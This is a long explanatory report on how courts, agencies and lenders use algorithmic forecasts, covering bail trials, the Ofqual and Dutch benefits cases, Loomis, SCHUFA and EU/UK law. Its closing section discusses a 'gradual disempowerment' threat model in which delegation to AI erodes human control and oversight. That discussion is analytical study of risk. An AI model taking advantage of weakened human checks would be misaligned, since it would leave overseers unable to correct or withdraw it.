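The formula's results also depend on its threshold. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge working alone imposed it on 25%. A more lenient formula based on the same risk scores would have led to less unnecessary cash bail but also released more of the risky defendants without it. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effect of poor forecasts from that of a strict threshold.

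Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts used to calculate the scores to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. This is weak evidence about newer models, and Llama 3 did not have the police officer's account of the arrest.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, confirms that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% got signature bonds when the score was hidden and 45% when it was available. But making the score available had no measurable effect on new crimes, missed court dates or days in jail. In the full trial, 28% of defendants with an available score committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with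 27% of the others.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool was bad at identifying risky defendants, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the score changed 6% of decisions and 5% of those defendants responded to bail, it would have changed defendants' behaviour in only about 3 cases in 1,000.

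### Kentucky's recommendations

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that an official recommendation can have more influence than the forecast behind it. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), Plausibly Exogenous' summary of the research, reports that judges there could already see each defendant's risk score before June 2011, when they also began to receive a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score.

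Recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the margin. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in half of those cases, the recommendations would have raised that share to 65–70%.

Judges learned little about a defendant's risk from the recommendation that they could not already learn from the score. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame they faced for mistakes. A judge can more easily defend releasing someone who then commits a crime if an official recommendation supported the release. If so, whoever set the cut-off gained real authority over marginal cases without making the forecast more accurate.

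This conflicts less with the Dane County result than it appears to, because the Kentucky figure is for marginal cases, where a small influence can change the decision, while the Dane County average includes many cases in which the judge and the formula already agreed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review of the research that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

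Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite an earlier study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to replace a lenient recommendation with harsher terms when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. If a tool recommends leniency for 100 Black defendants and 100 white ones, and judges override it for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones, the whole gap comes from the overrides. Kentucky introduced its tool to reform bail, but according to Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, it widened racial disparities in release and did not increase the total number of people released.

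### When judges override

Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who used risk scores in sentencing. As Lee and colleagues summarise the study, defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but judges were often lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time, and the tool did not bring the expected gains in public safety.

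The leniency towards young defendants may reflect a different goal rather than poor forecasting, because many judges may think young offenders are less to blame. But Pruss reports that, according to the same study, judges exercising discretion also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

Some judges are much better than others at overriding an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in one US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. For example, if a judge jailed ten people whom the algorithm would have released, those ten might be no riskier than ten people picked at random from the same group.

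The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

All of these judges had the same legal right to override the forecast, but only a few could improve on it by doing so. Banning overrides would waste the skill of the best judges, while allowing all overrides would let many bad decisions stand. A court could identify the best judges by recording what happened after each override, but it might need years of cases to tell skill from luck. It would also need to agree with its judges on the goal, or it might penalise those who were deliberately lenient to young people.

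The one judge in Dane County did better than the formula by some measures, which seems to conflict with these results. But the studies cover different courts, and the Dane County formula was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants. The judge there may also have been among the better-performing 10% of judges.

### Child protection hotlines

Staff at child protection hotlines decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and in some places they see a risk score as they decide. A 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues examined cases in which the displayed score was wrong. Lee and colleagues report that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

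This is some of the best field evidence that officials can notice a system's errors. The staff had information about the family that could conflict with a wrong score. They also had to do extra work to act on their doubts, which, in Aghion and Tirole's theory, makes an official less likely to intervene. But the staff could have been less likely to follow wrong scores and still have followed many of them.

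Human judgment can make decisions more equal. In a study of the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, summarised by Lee and colleagues, following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate at which reports were accepted for investigation. Staff decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Judges in Kentucky could also override their algorithm, but the way they did so widened a racial gap, so letting people override does not reliably make a system fairer or less fair.

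People may also be poor at catching errors when their only job is to check. Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Hotline staff may have differed because they were making the decision themselves, with the details of the report in front of them, while a monitor only has to approve or correct a recommendation.

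### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective US university whose admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. The score predicted the university's own decision, based on whom it had admitted before. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first, but no score led to automatic admission or rejection.

The researchers trained two models on slightly different years of data because they could not ethically give some applicants scores they knew were too low. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score the officers would see.

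When the models disagreed, their scores were about two points apart on average. Applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted only 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score had little effect on the officers' decisions.

This conclusion is slightly too strong. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of 0.42 percentage points would mean about a tenth more admissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and its upper end would mean about a quarter more. But if officers had relied heavily on the score, larger gaps between the two scores would probably have had consistently larger effects, and they did not.

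Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but as in Dane County, agreement between scores and decisions was a poor guide to the scores' influence. The models had learned from the officers' past decisions and would have predicted many of the new ones even if nobody had looked at the scores. Without the experiment, this agreement could have been mistaken for strong influence.

The experiment is evidence that arbitrary differences between two similar models had little effect on admissions. But every applicant had a score, so the results can't show what the officers would have done without scores. Having scores might have changed how much attention the officers gave each application, even if a move from 6 to 8 made little difference.

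### Pennsylvania's unused tool

Judges in Pennsylvania kept control of sentencing by ignoring the state's risk tool altogether, though often without meaning to resist it. The tool, introduced in 2020, adds up points for factors such as age, gender and previous convictions, but judges don't see the total. If the risk is low or high, "Additional Information" appears on the sentencing form, meaning the judge should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background.

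Pruss interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges. Only two of the judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Another judge did not believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. She thinks they were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges. If so, others may use this tool even less. The state sentencing commission's data also show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

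Distrust was only a secondary reason that judges in Pennsylvania avoided the risk tool, unlike the people in the previous section, who avoided an algorithm after they saw it make mistakes. A small majority of the judges supported using risk tools at some stage of the criminal process, but many found this one useless. In the two largest counties, the reports it recommended mostly contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. The reports could also take 60 days or more, so waiting for one might keep a low-risk defendant in jail longer. The pandemic had also disrupted the campaign to tell judges about the tool.

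One judge told Pruss they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But a judge who has never noticed the recommendation is not exercising independent judgment about it. Judges can disagree often with recommendations because of careful review, habit or a badly designed form, and only careful review would protect defendants from a mistaken forecast.

### Discretion in less visible places

When officials cannot ignore a system, they may exercise their discretion elsewhere. The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin studied police officers using crime-prediction software in Los Angeles and legal professionals using risk scores in a criminal court. According to Pruss, both groups feared that managers would use the technology to monitor them and limit their discretion. Some stalled, and some manipulated the data to make the system useless.

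According to Lee and colleagues, Brayne and Christin conclude that where an organisation does integrate these tools, they tend to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of its work rather than remove it.

The Public Safety Assessment, used in bail hearings, includes the current charge as an input. If a court expects its judges to follow the recommendation in nearly every case, a prosecutor could turn a signature bond into cash bail before the hearing starts by choosing a more serious charge. The court's records would show that the judge followed the recommendation, and nobody would count the prosecutor's choice as an override.

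A study that compares the judge's decisions with and without a score can miss this kind of discretion. In Dane County, the random assignment depended on a case number that prosecutors could not predict, which strengthened the experiment. But prosecutors might behave differently if they knew that every defendant would have a score.

### Setting and withdrawing the tools

Most of these studies measure the power to override a system in a single case. The hotline study also measures the power to notice errors, and Angelova and colleagues' results are indirect evidence about it. People outside the study usually hold the other two powers, which are to set the target and threshold and to change or withdraw the system. For example, the Dane County trial did not test different formulas, so it can't show how many more people would have got cash bail under a stricter one. Albright's study comes closest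 to measuring the power to set the target and threshold, because Kentucky's cut-off determined which defendants got a recommendation for leniency.

A 2010 state law required Pennsylvania's sentencing commission to develop a risk assessment tool, and its staff told Pruss that they had to go ahead despite more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile. Critics still got the commission to stop showing judges the risk scores. They also got it to change the target from rearrest to reconviction, because arrests depend partly on whom the police choose to stop. People with no role in any sentencing decision therefore influenced what the tool predicted, although they could not stop it. By getting the scores removed, they also helped make the tool easy for judges to ignore.

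Dane County officials decided to expand the use of the score before they knew whether it worked. Clark-Bernhardt's county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The final report came out four years later and found that the score had not reduced crime or missed court dates.

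## Inquiries, laws and court judgments on who decided

The Dane County trial measured how often a risk score changed a judge's decision. Unlike that trial, official inquiries and court cases can often show who knew about a tool's faults and who could have stopped its use, because they collect internal documents and question the people involved. A minister's letter can show who set a target, and a dated memo can show that an agency knew about an error.

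Governments usually open inquiries after something has gone wrong, so the records can't be used to estimate how common failure is. Three inquiries into failed systems could mean that three systems failed out of five, or out of five thousand. Witnesses at these inquiries also have reasons to blame each other or the algorithm.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Students still needed A-level grades, which universities use to decide whom to admit. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had schools submit the grade they expected each student to get in each subject, along with a ranking of the students.

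For most classes, Ofqual's statistical model used teachers' rankings of their students but not the grades they predicted. It estimated how many of each grade a school would get from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in rank order. If the model allotted a school's 20 chemistry students two As and five Bs, the student ranked third got a B, even if her teacher was certain she would have earned an A. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead. This helped private schools, which have more small classes, because teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's.

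The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades similar to that of previous years, so the model had to prevent grade inflation as well as predict each student's result. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told a parliamentary committee that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had chosen calculated grades instead.

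Ofqual published the A-level results on August 13. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, and teachers could not override the model. On August 15, Ofqual published rules for the promised appeals based on mock exams, but withdrew them within hours. On August 17, after protests across the country, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Students received their teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher.

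After the reversal, the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019. Unless the 2020 students were far better than the previous year's, the teachers' predictions were probably too generous on average, so the reversal does not show that teachers were better forecasters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Families in the Netherlands had much more trouble getting errors corrected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority ran the country's childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, under harsh rules against social security fraud. In 2013 the authority adopted a "risk classification model" to flag applicants who were supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate information. The model was partly self-learning, so it could adjust its own risk profiles as it processed data. The authority chose the criteria, which included dual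 nationality and low income as signs of risk.

An official reviewed the applications that the model flagged, but the system did not show why an application had a high score. Under the authority's reading of the law, a family that had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of the childcare fees, could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, so families who sued usually lost.

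As a result, the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. The group gives an algorithm a leading role in the scandal, but it is difficult to tell how much of the harm the model caused. In the best-known case, about 300 families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted the childcare agency the families used. A more lenient repayment rule would have helped those families, but a better model would not have.

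In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the case of the 300 families and should compensate them. She had no power to correct the error herself, and her superiors did not follow her advice. The memo became public only in 2020, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built its own system for detecting welfare fraud. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city tested a model called Smart Check from April to July 2023. The model used 15 data points to label applications for social assistance as "research-worthy" or not, and an employee then checked the label. The city committed to deciding after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

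According to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, early tests showed that the model was biased, so the city revised it. When the city used the revised model on real applications, some bias remained, including against women, and the city dropped the system. An article published by the Pulitzer Center reports that Smart Check was also ineffective in the pilot.

Rotterdam's model ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

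An employee who checks one application at a time would be unlikely to discover this kind of error. Suppose 900 women and 900 men file valid applications, and a model wrongly flags 135 of the women (15%) and 90 of the men (10%). Each mistake might look like an ordinary slip, and the bias appears only when someone counts them by group. Amsterdam could notice it because it compared results across groups.

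### Why some reversals are fast

England abandoned its model four days after the results came out, while Dutch families waited years. One reason is that English students could easily spot a surprising result. Many knew roughly what their teachers had expected, and hundreds of thousands opened their results on the same morning. The Dutch families received separate letters accusing them of wrongdoing. They had no second forecast to compare with the model's, and each family could believe it was the only one in trouble.

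England also had a replacement ready, because Ofqual had collected the teachers' grades. One announcement could change every student's result, and universities were about to fill their places, so ministers could not delay the decision. In the Netherlands, switching off the model would not have returned anyone's money. Officials had to reopen each case, and the families asking them to do so already had a reputation for fraud.

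Amsterdam stopped Smart Check while it was still a pilot. Employees could go back to handling applications as before, and the city had not spent years defending the model in court. These conditions make a pilot easier to drop than an established system, so Amsterdam's decision is only weak evidence that it would have withdrawn Smart Check after five years of use.

These differences suggest that a legal power to withdraw a system is much more useful when the people it harms can find each other and there is an alternative to the system. Three cases can't prove this, and the English students also had more political influence than low-income families with dual nationality, which alone might explain much of the difference in speed.

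### State v. Loomis

Courts usually examine a forecasting system through its effect on one person. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that did only slightly better than untrained volunteers in Dressel and Farid's experiment. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales.

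The same report contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures, because he could not check a secret formula, the scores described groups rather than him, and COMPAS took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, even though Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the weights secret. The court also found that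 the judge could consider his individual circumstances, and that a tool that ignored sex would be less accurate for both men and women.

The court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also can't be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also include written cautions, for example that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population and that some studies suggested it might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

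The exact boundaries of these limits are unclear. The court allows judges to use a low score to divert a prison-bound offender, which seems very close to using it to decide whether to imprison him.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had kept his discretion and given other reasons. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. This may be true, but he had an interest in defending his decision, and people are often unaware of what has influenced them. One judge's account of his own reasoning is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

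Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds a contradiction in the ruling. Judges have no reason to use a score if they may use it only when they would have given the same sentence without it, yet a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them.

The court could reply that a minor factor can still matter. Suppose a judge rules out probation at 10 points, and gives 5 points for the crime, 4 for the offender's record and 2 for a high COMPAS score. The score counts least, but the offender would have got probation without it. The ruling doesn't make clear whether the score would be "determinative" here. If it would be, Green's objection holds, but if not, judges can let scores change sentences as long as they also mention other reasons.

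Two justices who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson noted that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The justices were therefore trusting trial judges to oversee a tool that the justices themselves did not understand.

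### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

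OQ complained to the regional data protection regulator in 2018 and lost in 2020. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision under EU law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The judges started from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The second condition was met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases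 where the score was too low.

The judges also worried about a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score. The bank might have to give the applicant an explanation, but it could not explain the score because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave, as a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. That description shows how often banks agree with the score. As in Dane County, the rate of agreement may overstate the score's influence. Suppose banks reject 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have rejected 80 of them anyway because of their income. The score then changed 15 decisions. A bank probably depends on SCHUFA more than the Dane County judge depended on the printout, because the agency may be its only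 source on an applicant's debts to other companies.

The ruling also makes a score's legal status depend on how the recipient uses it. The same score could count as a decision if a bank rejects nearly everyone below a cut-off, but only as information if the bank investigates each applicant. The CJEU did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then returned to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law contains an exemption that allows such scoring.

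The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* looked at who had formal authority over the decision, while the CJEU in the SCHUFA case looked at who had real authority. Under the Wisconsin court's reasoning, SCHUFA would have had a good defence, because every bank kept the right to lend to people with low scores. Under the CJEU's reasoning, a court reviewing the use of COMPAS in Wisconsin would have to ask how strongly judges draw on the scores in practice, because their right to ignore the scores would not be enough. The rulings don't conflict, because the courts applied different laws, one on fair trials and the other on personal data. But the approach in *Loomis* would make it much easier for an institution to use a forecast without taking responsibility for it.

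### The rules in the EU and the UK

Three sets of rules now cover many of the decisions described so far.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's GDPR | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Bans them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. People must then be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | Since 2018 |
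| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | AI systems that the act classes as high-risk, including many used for credit, welfare, exams and courts | Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Allows most of them if people are told about the decision and can respond, get human intervention and contest it. Keeps tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records | Since February 2026 |

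Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid the ban by having an employee approve each result without really examining it. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder when one company produces the score and another approves it, because the score can count as a decision before any employee sees it. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a general prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

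Article 14 comes closest to requiring that someone have the power to notice errors and to override the system. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. But a developer can give overseers the means to notice a mistake without ensuring that they will. The duties for systems such as welfare and credit scores were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that took effect that July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). People in the EU still have their rights under Article 22.

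The UK has moved in the other direction. It inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A British lender can now generally automate a loan decision without finding an exception to a ban, as long as it provides the safeguards. But the act closes part of the "solely" loophole by treating a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, which gives them considerable influence over how many decisions the safeguards cover. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

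### Green's critique of human oversight

Green argues that rules like these depend on abilities that people mostly lack. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that a person must keep discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that none of the 7 precisely defines the term.

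He then compares these policies with research on how people behave. People often follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explaining the output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Green thinks this is partly because the task is unreasonable. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to catch its mistakes.

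His other objection is that oversight rules can make a bad system look acceptable. If an algorithm is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone, adding an employee who can't reliably correct it doesn't solve the problem, but it gives the agency someone to blame. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The companies behind the technology blamed the people using it. The investigators had made a serious mistake, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

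Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before using it. An agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is, as he believes police use of facial recognition is. It would then ask how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency could mostly automate decisions that follow clear rules if the algorithm has passed rigorous public tests. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

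These experiments would begin with members of the public in a laboratory and move on to the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Amsterdam's pilot resembles the testing part of his proposal, and it stopped a flawed system.

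The best reply is that approving a system in advance can't replace having a person handle the individual case. Even a well-tested system will sometimes have no way to record a relevant fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and somebody must be able to act on it. A person who has lost a benefit also has a good claim to be heard by someone who can restore it, whether or not such hearings make decisions more accurate on average. And the evidence on overrides is not all bad, as the child protection hotline staff and the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study showed. Green accepts that better design could help, for example if officials made a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation.

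Green's alternative also depends on a city council or the public being good at judging a model, and he gives little evidence that they would be. Ofqual held a public consultation on its plans for the 2020 grades and received more than 12,000 responses, but this did not prevent the failure in August. Approval could even protect a bad system, because an agency could answer its critics by pointing to the vote, giving the same false reassurance that Green sees in human oversight.

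This reply is a good argument for keeping human oversight alongside approval in advance, but not for relying on oversight alone. Dutch officials reviewed the applications that the model flagged. An official who cleared a family after reading its file could have corrected one mistake, but the model would still have counted dual nationality as a sign of risk for the next applicant.

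## Whether many small delegations add up to a loss of control

People as a whole could lose control over collective choices even if every court, bank and ministry that hands a forecast to a machine has good reasons and keeps the right to stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do and without any AI system trying to seize power.

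### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Only some parts of the argument concern forecasting. The rest depend on machines taking over most kinds of work.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice are the visible means of control, but governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. This is a claim about how societies already work, with or without machine forecasts.
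2. Machines replace that need. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. This takes automation across the whole economy, far beyond forecasting.
3. Competition rewards delegation. Firms and states that let machines decide outperform those that wait for people. This applies to forecasting as much as to any other task.
4. People lose the means to correct course. Workers can't strike if nobody needs their labour, and soldiers can't refuse orders that machines carry out. Those losses need wider automation, but forecasting contributes too. Officials who no longer understand a forecast can't tell when it is wrong, and a government that can predict a protest can stop it before it begins.

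The main historical evidence that people's control over a government depends on its need for them comes from states funded by oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments become less answerable to citizens when they don't depend on taxing them. This doesn't always happen. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people built while they had leverage may outlast that leverage, at least for a time.

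If the state responded by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, the economic problem would become a political one. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer need tax revenue from them.

Handing over forecasts alone would not make governments stop needing their citizens. The river town may buy only machine-made flood forecasts, but it still needs residents to pay property taxes and staff the shelters. What happens with forecasts can be evidence about competition and about people's ability to notice errors, but it is little evidence about whether governments will stop needing their citizens.

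### Algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that losing control to algorithms would matter even if their decisions were good. Algocracy is his word for government by algorithm. In his view, a public decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it can take part in the process and understand the reasons for it. Publishing the code doesn't help if nobody can follow how the system reached its result.

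Suppose a council closes a school because a system correctly forecasts that the pupils will be better off in ten years. Parents who can't follow the system's reasoning can trust or distrust the forecast, but they can't argue with it. Danaher considers this a loss even if the pupils benefit, while Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that outcomes will get worse for people. Proof that the forecasts are accurate would therefore reassure Kulveit and colleagues more than it would reassure Danaher.

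People already accept many public decisions they can't follow, which is a difficulty for Danaher. Few voters could check the equations in a physics-based weather model, but they can compare its forecast with the weather and vote out a mayor who ignores it. This suggests that an opaque forecast is easier to accept than an opaque recommendation. Anyone can check a forecast that the river will reach 22 feet against the gauge, but no measurement shows whether saving money mattered more than keeping the school. Danaher's objection is stronger for forecasts that take decades to check, because citizens then can't follow the reasoning or judge it by past results.

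### Lost forecasting skill

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill once a machine seems likely to take it over, which can happen before the machine does it well. A student who thinks AI will be forecasting floods by the time she graduates has a reason to study something else. An agency that then finds few trained applicants has a stronger reason to buy an AI system.

There is little direct evidence of how far this has gone. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, report that almost nobody has systematically studied how repeated reliance on language models affects people's ability to think through decisions for themselves. They define delegation narrowly, as acting on an AI system's advice about an important decision with little checking or comparison. Most studies measure what people intend to do or say they do, so nobody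 knows how common this kind of delegation is.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Most people can no longer work out a square root by hand, but they are not worse governed as a result. A skill matters for control when people need it to notice a system's errors or to manage without the system. A town with no skilled forecasters could still discover that its flood model overestimates water levels by comparing old forecasts with gauge readings. It would have much more trouble withdrawing the model, because nobody would be left to take over the forecasting. England could drop its exam model within days because teachers had already graded the students.

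The town can preserve its forecaster's skill without losing much accuracy. Suppose her typical error is 10 inches and the model's is 5. If the town relied on her alone for one forecast in twenty, the average of those typical errors would rise only to 5.25 inches. The town could avoid even that increase by having her write down a forecast before she sees the model's, then acting on the model's. But this takes her time, and a manager looking for savings may ask why the town pays for forecasts it never uses.

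### Pressure from faster rivals

In a competitive business, that manager may have no choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that don't, and may eventually be unable to compete.

Competition can drive out human oversight even when the oversight is worth its cost. Suppose two firms trade electricity using the same demand forecasts. One spends 2 million dollars a year on people who check each forecast before the firm acts. The other skips the checks and runs a 1% risk each year of a mistake that costs 500 million dollars. Checking is the better policy, because it avoids an average loss of 5 million dollars a year. But the firm that skips the checks has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without the mistake. By then it will have saved 40 million dollars, which it can use to undercut its rival. The firm that checks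 may go out of business before its rival makes the mistake that the checks were meant to prevent.

Competitive pressure is weaker on many of the bodies that make collective choices. A court with slow bail hearings doesn't lose defendants to a faster court, and a river town doesn't compete with the next town to evacuate first. The pressure on public bodies to automate comes instead from their budgets, which legislators can change. But states do compete with each other, and Kulveit and colleagues think that military and economic rivalry will push governments to automate even where no single agency has a competitor.

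A law that binds every rival could remove the advantage of cutting out human checks, and the electricity traders might welcome one. But the more money such a law costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement to work.

### Shared errors

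If many institutions choose the best forecasting system on the market, they may all end up with the same one. Suppose ten agencies watch for a danger and each misses it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use copies of one model, that chance is 10%.

| Who is watching | How often all ten miss the danger |
|---|---|
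| Ten independent forecasters | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten forecasters who all miss the same 1% of dangers and are otherwise independent | About 1 in 100 |
| Five copies each of two independent models | 1 in 100 |
| Ten copies of one model | 1 in 10 |

Every forecaster in the table misses 10% of dangers overall, so an auditor who tested the agencies one at a time would find no difference between the rows. Fully independent forecasters hardly exist, because most people and models learn from some of the same data. Even a small shared blind spot removes nearly all the protection of having ten independent forecasters. But adding a second independent model makes it ten times less likely that every forecaster will miss a danger.

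Variety also means more nights with a false alarm. Suppose each forecaster raises a false alarm on 10% of quiet nights. Ten independent forecasters would raise at least one on 65% of quiet nights, while ten copies of one forecaster would do so on only 10%. Independent forecasts are therefore most useful when somebody can work out which warning to believe, which takes some of the skill people may be losing.

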